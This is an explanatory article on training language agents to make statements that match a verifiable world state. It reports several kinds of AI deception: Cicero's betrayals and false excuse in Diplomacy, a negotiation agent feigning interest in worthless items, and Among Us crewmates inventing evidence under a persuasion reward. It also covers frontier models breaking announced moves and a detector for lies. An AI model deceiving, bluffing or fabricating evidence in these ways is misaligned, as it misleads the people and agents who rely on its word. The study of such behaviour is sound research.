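# Training language agents for grounded discussion: rewarding statements that match a verifiable world state

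## What an agent's statement can be checked against

A language agent is a language model that takes actions in an environment and exchanges messages with people or other agents. The environment may be a simulated world, a game or a software system, and in each a program can keep a complete log of what happened. Much of what the agent tells others, such as where it went, whom it met or which tests it ran, can be checked against this log. Training for grounded discussion scores the agent's statements against the log and rewards those that match, so that the agent becomes more likely to make such statements. An earlier paper, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021), uses "language agent" more narrowly, for a system that can only produce text.

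### Policies, rewards and partial views

A language model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens that came before. To turn the model into an agent, a designer writes each observation as text, adds it to the history of what the agent has seen and done, and has the model pick its next action from a list of legal ones. The agent's policy, π(a | τ), gives the probability of each action a given the history τ. Speaking is also an action, but the list of legal sentences is practically endless.

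Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The agent doesn't need to be shown correct answers, so the method appeals to researchers who have no human examples to copy. But the agent learns whatever raises the reward. Kenton and colleagues describe how this usually goes wrong. What the designer wants is hard to measure, so the designer rewards something related that is easier to measure, and the agent can then raise the reward without doing what the designer wants. In a game, for example, it is much easier to measure whether an agent wins than whether it is honest with its teammates.

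Agents have something to tell one another only because each sees just part of the world, a condition called partial observability. The environment has a full state, and an observation function determines which part of it each agent observes. An agent's history therefore contains only its own observations, its own actions and the messages it has received.

### Among Us and its log

Much of the work on checkable talk uses hidden-role games, in which a small informed group hides among an uninformed majority that tries to find it. The classic example is Mafia, a party game in which the hidden players choose a victim while everyone else's eyes are closed, and then all the players argue and vote. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) decided against Mafia because they considered players' statements in it unfalsifiable.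 A moderator knows the roles and could mark "I am a villager" as true or false, so this is slightly too strong, but the players have seen nothing happen and therefore have no testimony to check. The researchers chose Among Us instead, a 2018 video game in which players move between rooms and bodies lie where they fell.

The game is a simplified version of the commercial one. In training, four crewmates and one imposter play on a small grid of rooms. The crewmates do not know who the imposter is, and each has three to five tasks to finish in particular rooms. At every step a player sees which room it is in, who else is there, and who is entering or leaving. It cannot tell whether another player is working or standing still, so an imposter can fake a task by waiting. A crewmate working on a task sees nothing until the task is done, and may miss a murder in the same room. The imposter can kill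 a crewmate who shares its room, then has to wait before it can kill again.

Any player who finds a corpse can report it. Everyone then moves to a central room, and the environment announces who died and who made the report. The living players each speak twice, in random order, in messages of at most 20 tokens, and then vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, but nobody leaves if there is a tie or abstention wins. Crewmates win and receive a reward of +1 if they finish all the tasks or vote out the imposter. They lose and receive −1 once there are at least as many imposters as crewmates. Before the discussion and after each message, the environment also queries every living crewmate on whom it would vote for at that moment and stores the probabilities. These answers don't affect the game but are useful in training.

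*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds a game similar to Among Us whose engine logs the full state at every time step: each agent's room, whether it is moving down a corridor, its progress on tasks, and every body with its victim, place and time of death. Anyone can use this log to reconstruct an agent's path and compare it with what the agent later told the meeting. Having a log does not by itself make training favour true statements, though. The training arena in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also stores hidden and public state, computes rewards from it, and uses them to train agents to read and influence other players.

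### Three standards for one sentence

There are three things with which to compare a statement.

An agent's statement can be checked against the world state, the agent's history, or the agent's beliefs. A statement is true if it agrees with the world state, the full record of what is and was the case. It is grounded if it has support in the agent's history, which covers what the agent observed, what it did and what others told it. The environment holds both of these records because it produced the observations. A statement is honest if it agrees with what the agent believes, whether or not the belief is correct. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines truthfulness and honesty for a whole system. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, it states S only when S is true, and honest if it states S only when it believes S.

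An agent's beliefs are harder to check a statement against, because no log contains them. In a write-up of work from the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues distinguish three ways to infer beliefs from behaviour. A stated belief is the model's answer to a direct question, which is weak evidence if the model gains from answering falsely. A revealed belief shows in a choice, such as whether the model suggests a banana or an apple as a snack for someone who needs potassium. An accepted belief shows when an experimenter changes what the model observes and checks whether its behaviour changes too. Training with a faulty grader had taught one of their models to answer questions about fruit wrongly. When told that apples are low in potassium, it answered that they are high in it, and it reversed its answer when told the opposite. The model had to use the correct information to be wrong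 so reliably, and Hofstätter and colleagues count this as lying. If the answer stays the same whatever the model is told, their test is inconclusive.

The vote survey in Among Us records a stated belief in this sense, with probabilities attached. It covers only the imposter's identity, so it doesn't show whether a crewmate believes its own account of who walked where.

A crewmate might say, "I saw Green leave the room with the body," meaning that Green left the room where the body was. For now, we consider only the claim that Green left that room, not the claim that the crewmate saw it.

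| What happened | True | Grounded | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green left; the speaker saw it and believes it | yes | yes | yes |
| Green left; the speaker saw nothing, has a hunch and believes it | yes | no | yes |
| Green left; the speaker saw nothing, does not believe it and makes it up | yes | no | no |
| Green stayed; the speaker saw Green leave the room next door and mixed up the rooms | no | no | yes |
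| Green stayed; the imposter told the speaker that Green left, and the speaker believed it | no | yes | yes |
| Green stayed; the speaker saw nothing and makes it up | no | no | no |

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives an example of a speaker who makes up something true, taken from Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tells his interrogators to look for his comrade in the cemetery, convinced that the man is somewhere else, but the man turns out to be there. On the traditional definition of lying, the prisoner lied, because he said what he believed to be false and meant his captors to believe it. His statement would still have passed a check against the facts. The speaker who mixed up the rooms fails that check without having lied. Such mistakes are unsurprising, since histories often run to tens of thousands of tokens per player.

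The row about hearsay shows a weakness in the notion of groundedness. Yuan and colleagues sort accusations into those the accuser has observed grounds for, those that derive from testimony, and those with no support. An accusation derives from testimony if another player named the same suspect earlier in the meeting. This condition is easy to meet, since the imposter can say "It's Green" without giving a reason, and everyone who repeats the accusation then counts as having support.

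The words "I saw" make a claim about the speaker, which can also be checked against the environment. If a verifier (the program or model that decides whether a claim agrees with the record) looks up only Green's movements, it will pass a made-up sighting that happens to be right about Green. It will reject that sighting if it also looks up what was in the speaker's view. Whether a verifier can catch a fabrication therefore depends a good deal on how the message is phrased. Sarkar and colleagues quote "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" as a typical message from their trained crewmates. It doesn't include "I saw", so if Green was in fact leaving, nothing in the world state contradicts it, regardless of how the speaker arrived at it.

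### When a true sentence deceives

Suppose the imposter says it. Green did leave the room, and the imposter saw this and believes it. But Green left while the victim was still alive, and the imposter killed the victim a moment later. The statement is true, grounded and honest, but it will probably lead the others to vote out an innocent player. Philosophers call this kind of remark a palter. Evans and colleagues use "broad truthfulness" for a standard that would forbid it. Their ordinary, narrower standard allows it because that standard doesn't depend on how the listener reacts.

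To count the remark as deception one needs a definition that looks at the listener. Kenton and colleagues adapt theirs from biologists' work on animal signals. An agent's signal is deceptive when

1. a receiver registers something, Y, from the agent, where Y may be the withholding of a signal;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the agent and that would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
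3. X is not the case.

Here Y is the remark about Green, and X is the claim that Green walked away from a corpse. The remark meets all three conditions even though every word of it was true: voting against Green is a sensible response to X, that vote helps the imposter, and X is false.

Kenton and colleagues left intention and belief out of the definition on purpose, because nobody knows how to establish reliably what an AI system intends. The definition instead relies on benefit, which for a trained agent means more reward or less loss. A falsehood that doesn't benefit the agent counts as an error. Designers can therefore try to remove the benefit of deceiving by changing what the agent gains from, and a groundedness reward is an attempt to do that.

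Other researchers include intention in their definitions of deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires that the deceiver intentionally cause the target's decision, that the target hold a false belief, and that the deceiver not share that belief. In its war game example, a weak player defends when an honest policy would have it retreat, so that the opponent will not attack. The definitions give different results for honest mistakes that help the speaker. If a crewmate mixes up two rooms, believes its own story, and the vote that follows helps it win, this counts as deception under Kenton and colleagues' definition but not under the intention-based ones. That looks like a fault in the behavioural definition when applied to a single remark. It matters less over a long training run, because training makes a mistake more frequent if it keeps earning reward,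 and the result is hard to tell apart from a strategy.

Kenton and colleagues also make no exception for deception that benefits the listener, such as a white lie. In Among Us, the crewmates trained by Sarkar and colleagues sometimes invented evidence to get the right player voted out. This helped the whole team and gave teammates a true belief about the imposter, but it also gave them a false belief about what the speaker had seen. It was still deception, which from here on means leading a listener to a false belief for the sake of some goal, whether by false statements or true ones.

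### Task reward plus agreement

Sarkar and colleagues end their paper by calling the optimisation of truthfulness an important future direction. Yuan and colleagues likewise suggest training agents "whose discussion is explicitly optimized for groundedness". Neither spells out a formula, but the simplest one is

R = T + λG

where T is the ordinary task reward, G is a score that rises when the agent's statements agree with the record, and λ is a weight that the designer picks. G has a practical attraction apart from honesty. A win or a loss arrives once, at the end of the game, and tells the training algorithm little about which message helped. G can arrive straight after each message.

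The weight is hard to set because a small one may not deter false statements and a large one can reward prolonging the game. In Among Us, the difference in reward between losing and winning is 2. If a made-up sighting raises the crew's chance of winning by ten percentage points, it adds 0.2 to the expected reward, so a penalty of 0.1 will not deter it. If the verifier catches only half of all inventions, the penalty has to exceed 0.4. But if the weight is so large that every true message earns 1, an additional discussion adds 2, because a crewmate speaks twice in each. That is as much as turning a loss into a win, so the crewmate has a reason to leave the imposter in the game and keep talking.

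Even with a workable weight, the designer still has to define G, and must first choose which record to score statements against. Scoring against the world state rewards inventions that happen to be true and punishes a crewmate who faithfully repeats a falsehood the imposter told it. Scoring against the speaker's own history reverses both results, but a crude version also punishes good reasoning. For example, a crewmate may infer from who was standing in the corridor that Green must have left, even though its history contains no record of Green leaving. Evans and colleagues address a related difficulty by objecting only to negligent falsehoods, which a system should have recognised as probably false given the information it had.

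The designer must also decide whether G grades whole messages or single claims. If it grades whole messages, one wrong detail makes an otherwise useful report fail. Grading single claims requires a way to split sentences into claims, and a choice between adding the scores and averaging them. Adding rewards an agent for talking more, while averaging rewards it for surrounding one doubtful claim with safe ones, such as "I am in the central room".

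The verifier may be a fixed program that looks things up in the log, a language model that judges the message, or both. A program is predictable, but it can only handle claims in a form it recognises. A judging model can handle free-form language, but it makes errors of its own, and agents learn to exploit them during training. The fruit answers that Hofstätter and colleagues studied, for example, came from models that had learned to satisfy a grader with a blind spot.

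How G scores silence may be the most consequential choice. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that never says anything satisfies both of their conditions. If G subtracts for false claims and gives nothing for true ones, a crewmate who is unsure does best to keep quiet, while rewarding true claims encourages chatter. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, with no truth term in the reward, the crew sometimes learned to output blank lines in the discussion, so that only the imposter spoke, and then voted out whoever had spoken. They prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. Silence can also mislead. A player who saw the murder and stays quiet because the vote is already going its way has not lied under the traditional definition, which requires a statement, but may well have deceived under Kenton and colleagues' definition, which counts a withheld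 signal. If G scores only what agents say, that player gets the same zero as a silent player who saw nothing.

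## Tying what an agent says to what it plans to do

A crewmate's testimony is about the past, so an observer can check it against a log. But cooperating agents also tell one another what they are going to do, and no record of events can confirm a promise when the agent makes it. An observer can instead test the promise in two ways, and an agent can pass either test and fail the other. If the agent's plan is on record, comparing the promise with the plan tests whether the agent was sincere. Once the agent has acted, comparing the promise with the action tests whether the agent kept its word.

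### An agent that learned to bluff

An early negotiation agent, described in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), learned to mislead people without being told to. It played a bargaining game in which two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has its own values for the items, adding up to 10, and cannot see the other's. The players exchange free text, and then each enters the deal it thinks they have reached. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if they give up.

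The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they added reinforcement learning and planning. For reinforcement learning, the agent bargained with a fixed copy of the imitation model and received its own final score as the reward. For planning, it drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation after each, and sent the message with the best average score. With both methods combined, the agent averaged 8.3 points against the imitation model's 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.6 to their 4.2, counting failed negotiations as zero, but it reached a deal with them only 57% of the time, compared with 77% for the imitation model.

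Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which an agent first showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave it up as a concession. In their example, the agent values the two hats at 5 points each and the four books and the ball at zero. It offers the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refuses, the agent asks for just the hats, and the person accepts. The agent scores 10 points, the most it could get, and the person scores 6.

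Lewis and colleagues give no rate for this behaviour, and asking for too much at the start is ordinary haggling. But this kind of deception would be hard to catch by checking sentences, because the agent's opening offer is a proposal, which is neither true nor false. The offer misled the person by suggesting that the agent wanted the books. They also point out that imitation alone offers some protection, because people in their data were mostly honest and a model that copies them is unlikely to produce a deceptive message. Such a message may still earn a high score, so selecting messages by score favours some deception that imitation would have made rare.

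### How Cicero chose its messages

Cicero, an agent that Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, chooses its moves separately from its words. In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. One player's unit can support another's, so players need allies, but the rules don't force them to keep agreements. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) gave Diplomacy agents a protocol for negotiating joint plans as binding contracts. Cicero, by contrast, had to play with people in ordinary language and under the game's standard rules.

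Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, started from 40,408 online games with about 12.9 million messages. They wanted to label each message with an "intent", meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make, this turn and over the next few, if nobody said anything further. They trained a model to predict moves from conversation rather than using the players' actual moves as labels, because the sender may have lied or a later message may have changed the plan. Before training, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. A turn looked dishonest if a dialogue model predicted that a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would follow it.

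To label a message, the researchers gave this intent model the conversation only up to that message, then added invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders, so that the model would treat the matter as agreed. On a small test set, the labels contained the moves under discussion 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler method. Each label describes what the message commits its sender to, whether or not the sender meant it.

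The researchers then trained a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, p(y | x, z), to predict each human message y from the context x (the conversation and the state of the board) and the intent z. Because z was an input, they could supply moves of their choice during play and get a message that fitted them.

During play a planner supplied the moves. It predicted each player's behaviour by assuming that player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

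Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected value given everyone else's policies, π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ is a model of what a human would do after the same conversation. The KL term measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ. The larger λ is, the closer the planner's predictions are to typical human behaviour rather than to whatever serves the player best. The planner then chose Cicero's own moves for their expected value, with a slight preference for moves that a human would make after such a conversation. For the recipient, it chose the plausible moves that were best for Cicero. The intent contained both sets of moves. A model that imitated human players filled in the moves for later turns. The planner planned again from scratch whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and Cicero played its latest plan at the end of the turn.

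Several filters then checked the drafts. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, screened for nonsense. Another filter rejected drafts that made the intended moves seem less likely, and in a test on 1,013 messages it caught 65% of those it should have rejected. A third estimated how the other players would react and dropped drafts that lowered the expected value of Cicero's planned moves, to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to the victim. So Cicero's proposals were supposed to match its plans, but it could withhold plans that would do harm if revealed.

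Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its mean score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Two expert players, both members of the research team, rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that did not receive intents and 76% for one that saw only the conversation. These ratings compare a message with the plan behind it at the time, so they don't measure how often Cicero went on to do what it had promised.

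### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Mike Lewis, who led the 2017 negotiation study and also worked on Cicero, wrote on Twitter that its messages match the moves it plans at the time, but that those plans sometimes change. Park, Goldstein and colleagues, however, reviewed the game transcripts for their survey *AI Deception* (2024) and reported premeditated deception, betrayals and a bald-faced lie.

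Park and colleagues take their example of premeditated deception from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed this. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

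The order of the messages doesn't quite prove this. Cicero replanned after every message, so its plan could have swung towards England and then back to Germany, with each message matching the plan of the moment. That seems far-fetched, because it requires two reversals that happen to leave England deceived. The dialogue model may instead have written a promise that the plan didn't contain. The experts had judged 7% of unfiltered messages inconsistent with the plan, and the relevant filter missed about a third of the messages it was meant to catch, so a few in every hundred probably got through. Or the promise may have concerned a later turn, for which the planner had not chosen any moves. We can't tell which explanation is right from the transcript alone, but we could if we had the intent behind each message.

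So the example does not show that Cicero had a stored plan to betray England when it made the promise. The promise probably still counts as deception under Kenton and colleagues' behavioural definition, since England came to rely on a defence that wasn't coming and Cicero's side stood to gain.

The betrayals, in which Cicero made an agreement and later attacked its partner, fit Lewis's account better. Cicero's promises may well have matched its plans when it made them, but sincere promises are of little use to a partner if they are repeatedly broken, and the design gave Cicero little reason to keep them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the whole game. People who change their minds in good faith usually warn those who are counting on them. Cicero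 had no mechanism for this, and the value filter would tend to block such a warning whenever surprise was useful.

Cicero told the bald-faced lie after an outage, when it explained its absence to another player with a story about a girlfriend. No change of plan could excuse this, because the statement was false when Cicero made it. Intents contained only moves, so conditioning the dialogue model on them did not constrain the statement. The model had learned from human players, for whom such an excuse could be true. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, and the other players had not been told which games included an AI.

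These cases show how little of a conversation the method controlled. The intent determined which moves a message should fit, but the dialogue model learned its wording by imitating people. The reinforcement learning that improved the planner did not simulate conversations, because Bakhtin and colleagues thought that would take far too much computation. The dialogue model was therefore never rewarded or penalized for how its wording affected anyone. This removed the incentive that had taught the 2017 agents to bluff, but it also left no way for training to teach Cicero to phrase things less misleadingly. That would require applying the reward to the messages themselves, for example based on what listeners come to believe.

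### Comparing promises with later moves

Diplomacy players can lie about their plans, but they cannot hide their orders once a turn is over. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's value function, which estimates how good a set of moves is for each player, to look for offers that seem too good to be true. Suppose a sender S asks a recipient R to make the move r′ and promises to make s′ in return. Let r be what R would otherwise do, and s what S might do instead of keeping the promise. The researchers compute

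Bait = V_R(r′, s′) − V_R(r, s′)

Switch = V_R(r′, s′) − V_R(r′, s)

Edge = V_S(r′, s) − V_S(r, s)

where V_R and V_S are the values to the recipient and the sender. Bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting an honest offer. Switch is what the recipient would lose if the sender broke the promise, and Edge is what the sender would gain by having the recipient fall for it. A small neural network combines these numbers with a representation of the message's text and decides whether the message is a lie.

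In a test on 1,000 messages, including 80 that their senders had marked as lies, the detector caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one true message, giving a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.238. Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model given the text, the board and Cicero's predictions, caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages. Most of the lies the detector missed contained no explicit proposal that the software could turn into moves. To deter lying with such a detector, a designer would have to set the penalty at more than four times the gain from lying.

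Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran the detector on a larger collection of games that included Cicero. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so human reviewers compared the sender's promises with its final orders. They confirmed 73% of the detector's flags. The drop from 95% may partly reflect a change in what counts as a lie, since senders who mark their own messages know whether they meant a promise, while reviewers who see only the orders cannot tell whether the sender lied or later changed its plan.

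To separate the two, an experimenter also needs to know the agent's plan. Most current language agents have no separate planner like Cicero's, so the experimenter has to ask the agent for its plan. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six economic games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately wrote down its plan, publicly announced a move, and then chose its actual move after reading everyone's announcements. The researchers count an announcement as broken if the actual move differs from it. Their premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the private plan.

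The share of announcements that each model broke varied widely between games for all three models tested, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill and each diner is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' expense. It broke only 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude's rate ranged from zero in Weakest Link to 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Llama's ranged from 10.2% in a game about overfishing to 98.6% in one about a bar that is fun only when it is less than half full.

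In the games with the highest rates, over 90% of the broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan when it made them, so a change of mind could explain few of them. The figure was only 4.5% for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where a change of mind could explain most of the broken announcements. Cicero's method of making messages fit a plan would address only the announcements that differed from the plan from the start.

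Agents whose announcements don't match their plans aren't always acting selfishly. Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma kept announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, and earned 2.99 per round on average. GPT-5.2 agents all ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00. A reward for matching announcements to plans would penalise both groups about equally. Honesty also doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Shi and colleagues mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude, about nine in ten first-round announcements were false, because agents promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, all the agents announced expensive meals and ordered them, and still earned 2.00. An agent that trusts announcements can do far worse among agents that don't treat them as commitments. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned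 2.62.

These rates depend on plans that the models wrote on request, and Shi and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect what produces a model's choices. The rates also depend on the prompts, which told each agent to maximise its own outcome and asked separately what it would do and what it would say. This wording suggests that the two answers might differ.

Shi's (2026) master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception*, compares these repeated games with two other settings. In the first, nine models played one-shot games with prescribed announcements, and most deception occurred without the model's written reasoning showing any awareness of it. A private plan would be of limited use for catching such deception. The second was a simulation in which agents gathered resources and could talk freely but did not have to announce anything. The premeditated deception Shi found there took the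 form of strategic silence, which left no message to compare with a plan.

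## Rewarding messages that lead listeners to the right answer

Unlike Cicero's designers, Sarkar and colleagues rewarded the messages themselves. They had no transcripts of people playing Among Us, so their crewmates started from a general language model and learned by trial and error to discuss murders. A crewmate earned reward when its message led the crew to put more probability on the true imposter.

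The language model was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, a recurrent network. It carries a running summary of the text forward from token to token, whereas the more common transformer looks back over the text itself. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the game has lasted. Between murders, the model picks its moves from a multiple-choice list in which every legal action has its own token, and in discussions it writes freely.

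During training, the researchers survey the crewmates between messages and treat the resulting voting probabilities as the crewmates' beliefs. On their poster, they call this a "proxy" for belief.

### Teaching crewmates to listen

The researchers first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding crewmates for winning and, to a lesser degree, for finishing tasks. This taught the crewmates to play but not to work out who the imposter was. Winning or losing is a poor guide to whether a vote was right, since a crewmate can vote correctly and lose, or vote wrongly and win because its teammates outvote it. Even a model that could already spot imposters soon lost the skill when trained this way, and voted for everyone with equal probability.

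To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues added a listening loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −log π(q | τ)

Here q is a vote for the true imposter and τ is the crewmate's history. The loss is zero if the crewmate is certain of the right player. It is about 1.1 if the crewmate splits its belief evenly among three suspects, and it grows without limit as the probability it gives the right player approaches zero. The environment supplies the answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The loss applies at every survey, including the one before anyone has spoken, so a crewmate learns to draw conclusions from what it saw as well as from what it hears.

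The probabilities must add up to one, so a crewmate can't lower its loss by suspecting everybody. Some rewards for judging other players lack this protection. In *AVCORP* (2026), which trains models to identify hidden Evil players, one of the original rewards gave 0.6 times the share of players with a valid suspicion level, plus 0.4 times the share of Evil players rated as strongly or extremely suspicious. A model could collect the full reward by rating everyone as strongly suspicious. The researchers replaced this reward and another that had the same weakness with rewards that compare the model's judgements with the true roles.

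### Rewarding the speaker

There is no correct message that a crewmate could learn to reproduce, so Sarkar and colleagues trained speaking with reinforcement learning. They add up the beliefs of the living crewmates,

B_t = Σ_k π^k(q | τ_t^k)

where k runs over all crewmates alive at time t, and reward a crewmate that has just spoken with

r_t = B_t − B_t′

where t′ is the time of the previous survey.

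Suppose Red is the imposter and has killed one of the four crewmates. The three survivors assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to Red being the imposter, so B is 0.9. One of them tells the others that it saw Red leave the room where the body is, and the probabilities rise to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. B is now 1.7, and the speaker earns the increase of 0.8.

The speaker would earn the same 0.8 if it had been alone at the other end of the map the whole time and made up the sighting. It would lose reward for truthfully reporting that Green had left the room if this made the others suspect Green instead of Red. The only fact from the world state in the formula is the imposter's identity, so a message scores well if it shifts the crew's suspicion toward the imposter, whether or not the message is true. The researchers gave this reward a weight of 1, so before discounting, a made-up sighting that earns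 0.8 is worth 40% of the difference between losing and winning the game.

Unlike a fixed reward for every true message, this design doesn't let a crewmate earn more by splitting an accusation into two messages, because the two changes in B add up to the same total. Prolonging the game also brings little extra reward once the crew is nearly certain, because B can barely rise any further. But if the imposter lowers B by sowing doubt, the crewmates can earn reward for raising it again.

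The speaking reward encourages exaggeration. During a game the speaker doesn't know who the imposter is and has to act on a suspicion. Suppose a listener divides its belief evenly among three suspects, and a convincing accusation moves it to 0.6 for the accused and 0.2 for each of the others. The speaker gains 0.27 if the accusation is correct and loses 0.13 if it is wrong, so it comes out ahead on average if it is right more than a third of the time, the accuracy of a random guess. Above that accuracy, its average reward is highest when the listener ends up completely certain. A speaker with a 40% suspicion therefore gets the most reward on average by presenting it as proof.

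A listener minimises the listening loss on average when its confidence matches how often it is right. On their project page, the researchers describe the aim as listening "in a calibrated fashion". The same training still teaches crewmates to overstate evidence when they speak.

### How the discussions broke down

Sarkar and colleagues needed three more measures to keep the discussions going in usable English. The first penalized each token for drifting from the original RWKV model, π₀, by subtracting λ log(π/π₀) from the reward. The average of this penalty is the same KL divergence that kept Cicero's planner close to human play. When λ was too low, the crewmates produced random tokens instead of English after a few rounds of training and stopped improving.

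Reinforcement learning also made the tokens that stood for moves more likely in general, so they began to appear in the middle of conversations. The researchers countered this with a world-modelling loss, −log π(o_{t+1} | τ_t, a_t), which trains the model to predict its next observation o_{t+1} after taking action a_t. This preserves the model's command of ordinary text and helps a recurrent network remember what it has seen. It also made the crewmates' messages resemble the environment's observations, such as "You see Player Green leaving to room 2", which teammates could understand more easily. The loss may also have made evidence easier to invent, since a model that can predict observations can write a plausible one whether or not it happened.

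The third measure was to freeze one crewmate, which kept using a policy trained only to listen. Without this measure, the crew could agree on a convention such as the silence described earlier. In another convention, all the crewmates waited in the starting room, where they either witnessed the murder or voted out whoever left. The crew won nearly every game at first with either convention, but both worked only if every crewmate followed them and the imposter didn't know about them. A frozen teammate can't take part in a new convention, so the others have to talk to it.

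Trained players elsewhere have settled on conventions that do involve talking. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Werewolf, a game similar to Mafia in which one villager, the Seer, can inspect another player each night. The Seer says whom it inspected, complains that two players are pushing the group to target Shirley, and announces its vote. The other three villagers, including Shirley herself, repeat the complaint and the vote word for word. All four then vote out a werewolf. The three add no evidence of their own, but their messages do coordinate the vote. Copying can also help the other side. In Chameleon, a game outside the training set, the hidden player copied what the ordinary players said about a suspect.

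### What the training achieved

For their main comparison, Sarkar and colleagues used a two-by-two grid of rooms, with four tasks per crewmate. The imposter and one crewmate used the listening-only policy. The original RWKV models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, won less than 20% of their games. Reinforcement learning alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate well above both. Adding the listening loss raised it much further, and the full method, which also includes the speaking reward, won about twice as often as reinforcement learning alone.

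Most of that gain came from listening. The speaking reward added relatively little, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to crewmates already sharing their suspicions without it. Even this small difference is hard to attribute to the speaking reward, because the researchers also changed the weight of the listening loss. For stability, they set it to 3.0 in the full method and 0.1 in the version without the speaking reward.

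A small model was also enough for listening. The 1.5-billion-parameter model identified the imposter 20% of the time before training and 62% of the time after training with the listening loss on games with random moves. A model with 169 million parameters reached 60%, and one with 7 billion reached 65%.

A crew that does well against a fixed imposter may still be easy to fool, so the researchers also trained the two sides against each other in turns. They reversed the sign of the speaking reward for the imposter, so it gained when belief in its guilt fell. After a few rounds, the crew's win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on the training run. The imposters learned to accuse other players in the crewmates' style. Crewmates that hadn't seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, which sometimes helped the imposter.

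### Invented evidence

The crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever was most likely to convince the others to vote out the right player. Sarkar and colleagues give a handful of sample discussions but do not report how often this happened, although they had a log they could have used to count false claims.

In one of these, Yellow finds Purple's body in room (2,0). Green first says "I don't know." Red, the imposter, accuses Green, who on its next turn says that the body is in room (1,0) and that Red killed Blue. Both the room and the victim are wrong. Blue is alive and speaks next, saying it believes Red is the imposter. The crew votes Red out and wins. In another sample, a crewmate reports seeing the imposter leave a room. The researchers present this as a real observation, but the other crewmate suspects the wrong player, the vote is tied, and the imposter stays in the game. Two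 games can't show which kind of message works better on average, but the first shows that a message could help the crew win even with most of its details wrong.

The listeners may not have paid much attention to the evidence. Sarkar and colleagues found that naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player. In an example on the project page, a crewmate says that Player 4 and Player 0 are both innocent, then votes against Player 4, who is the imposter. If naming a player is enough to raise suspicion, many invented details may not have persuaded anyone. They could have remained after training anyway, because reinforcement learning makes every part of a rewarded message more likely, including parts that had no effect.

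Listeners trained to find the truth can still accept false testimony. A crewmate that invents a sighting of Red probably does so because it suspects Red, and if its suspicions are better than chance, the false sighting is still useful evidence for the others. The listening loss then trains them to believe it. Listeners would learn to ignore such claims only if crewmates invented evidence against players at random, or if imposters invented it just as often and just as convincingly.

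### Poor memory or a lasting feature

Sarkar and colleagues say the crewmates may have made things up because small models can't recall information precisely, or the behaviour may be "a fundamental feature" that will remain in larger models.

Green's message about Blue looks more like poor recall or confusion, since claiming that a living player is dead doesn't make an accusation more convincing. Larger models also misremember. Even the strongest of the three frontier models that Yuan and colleagues tested got 15.1% of its checkable location claims wrong. None of those models had trained with a reward for convincing teammates, so the figure reflects recall rather than the effects of the speaking reward.

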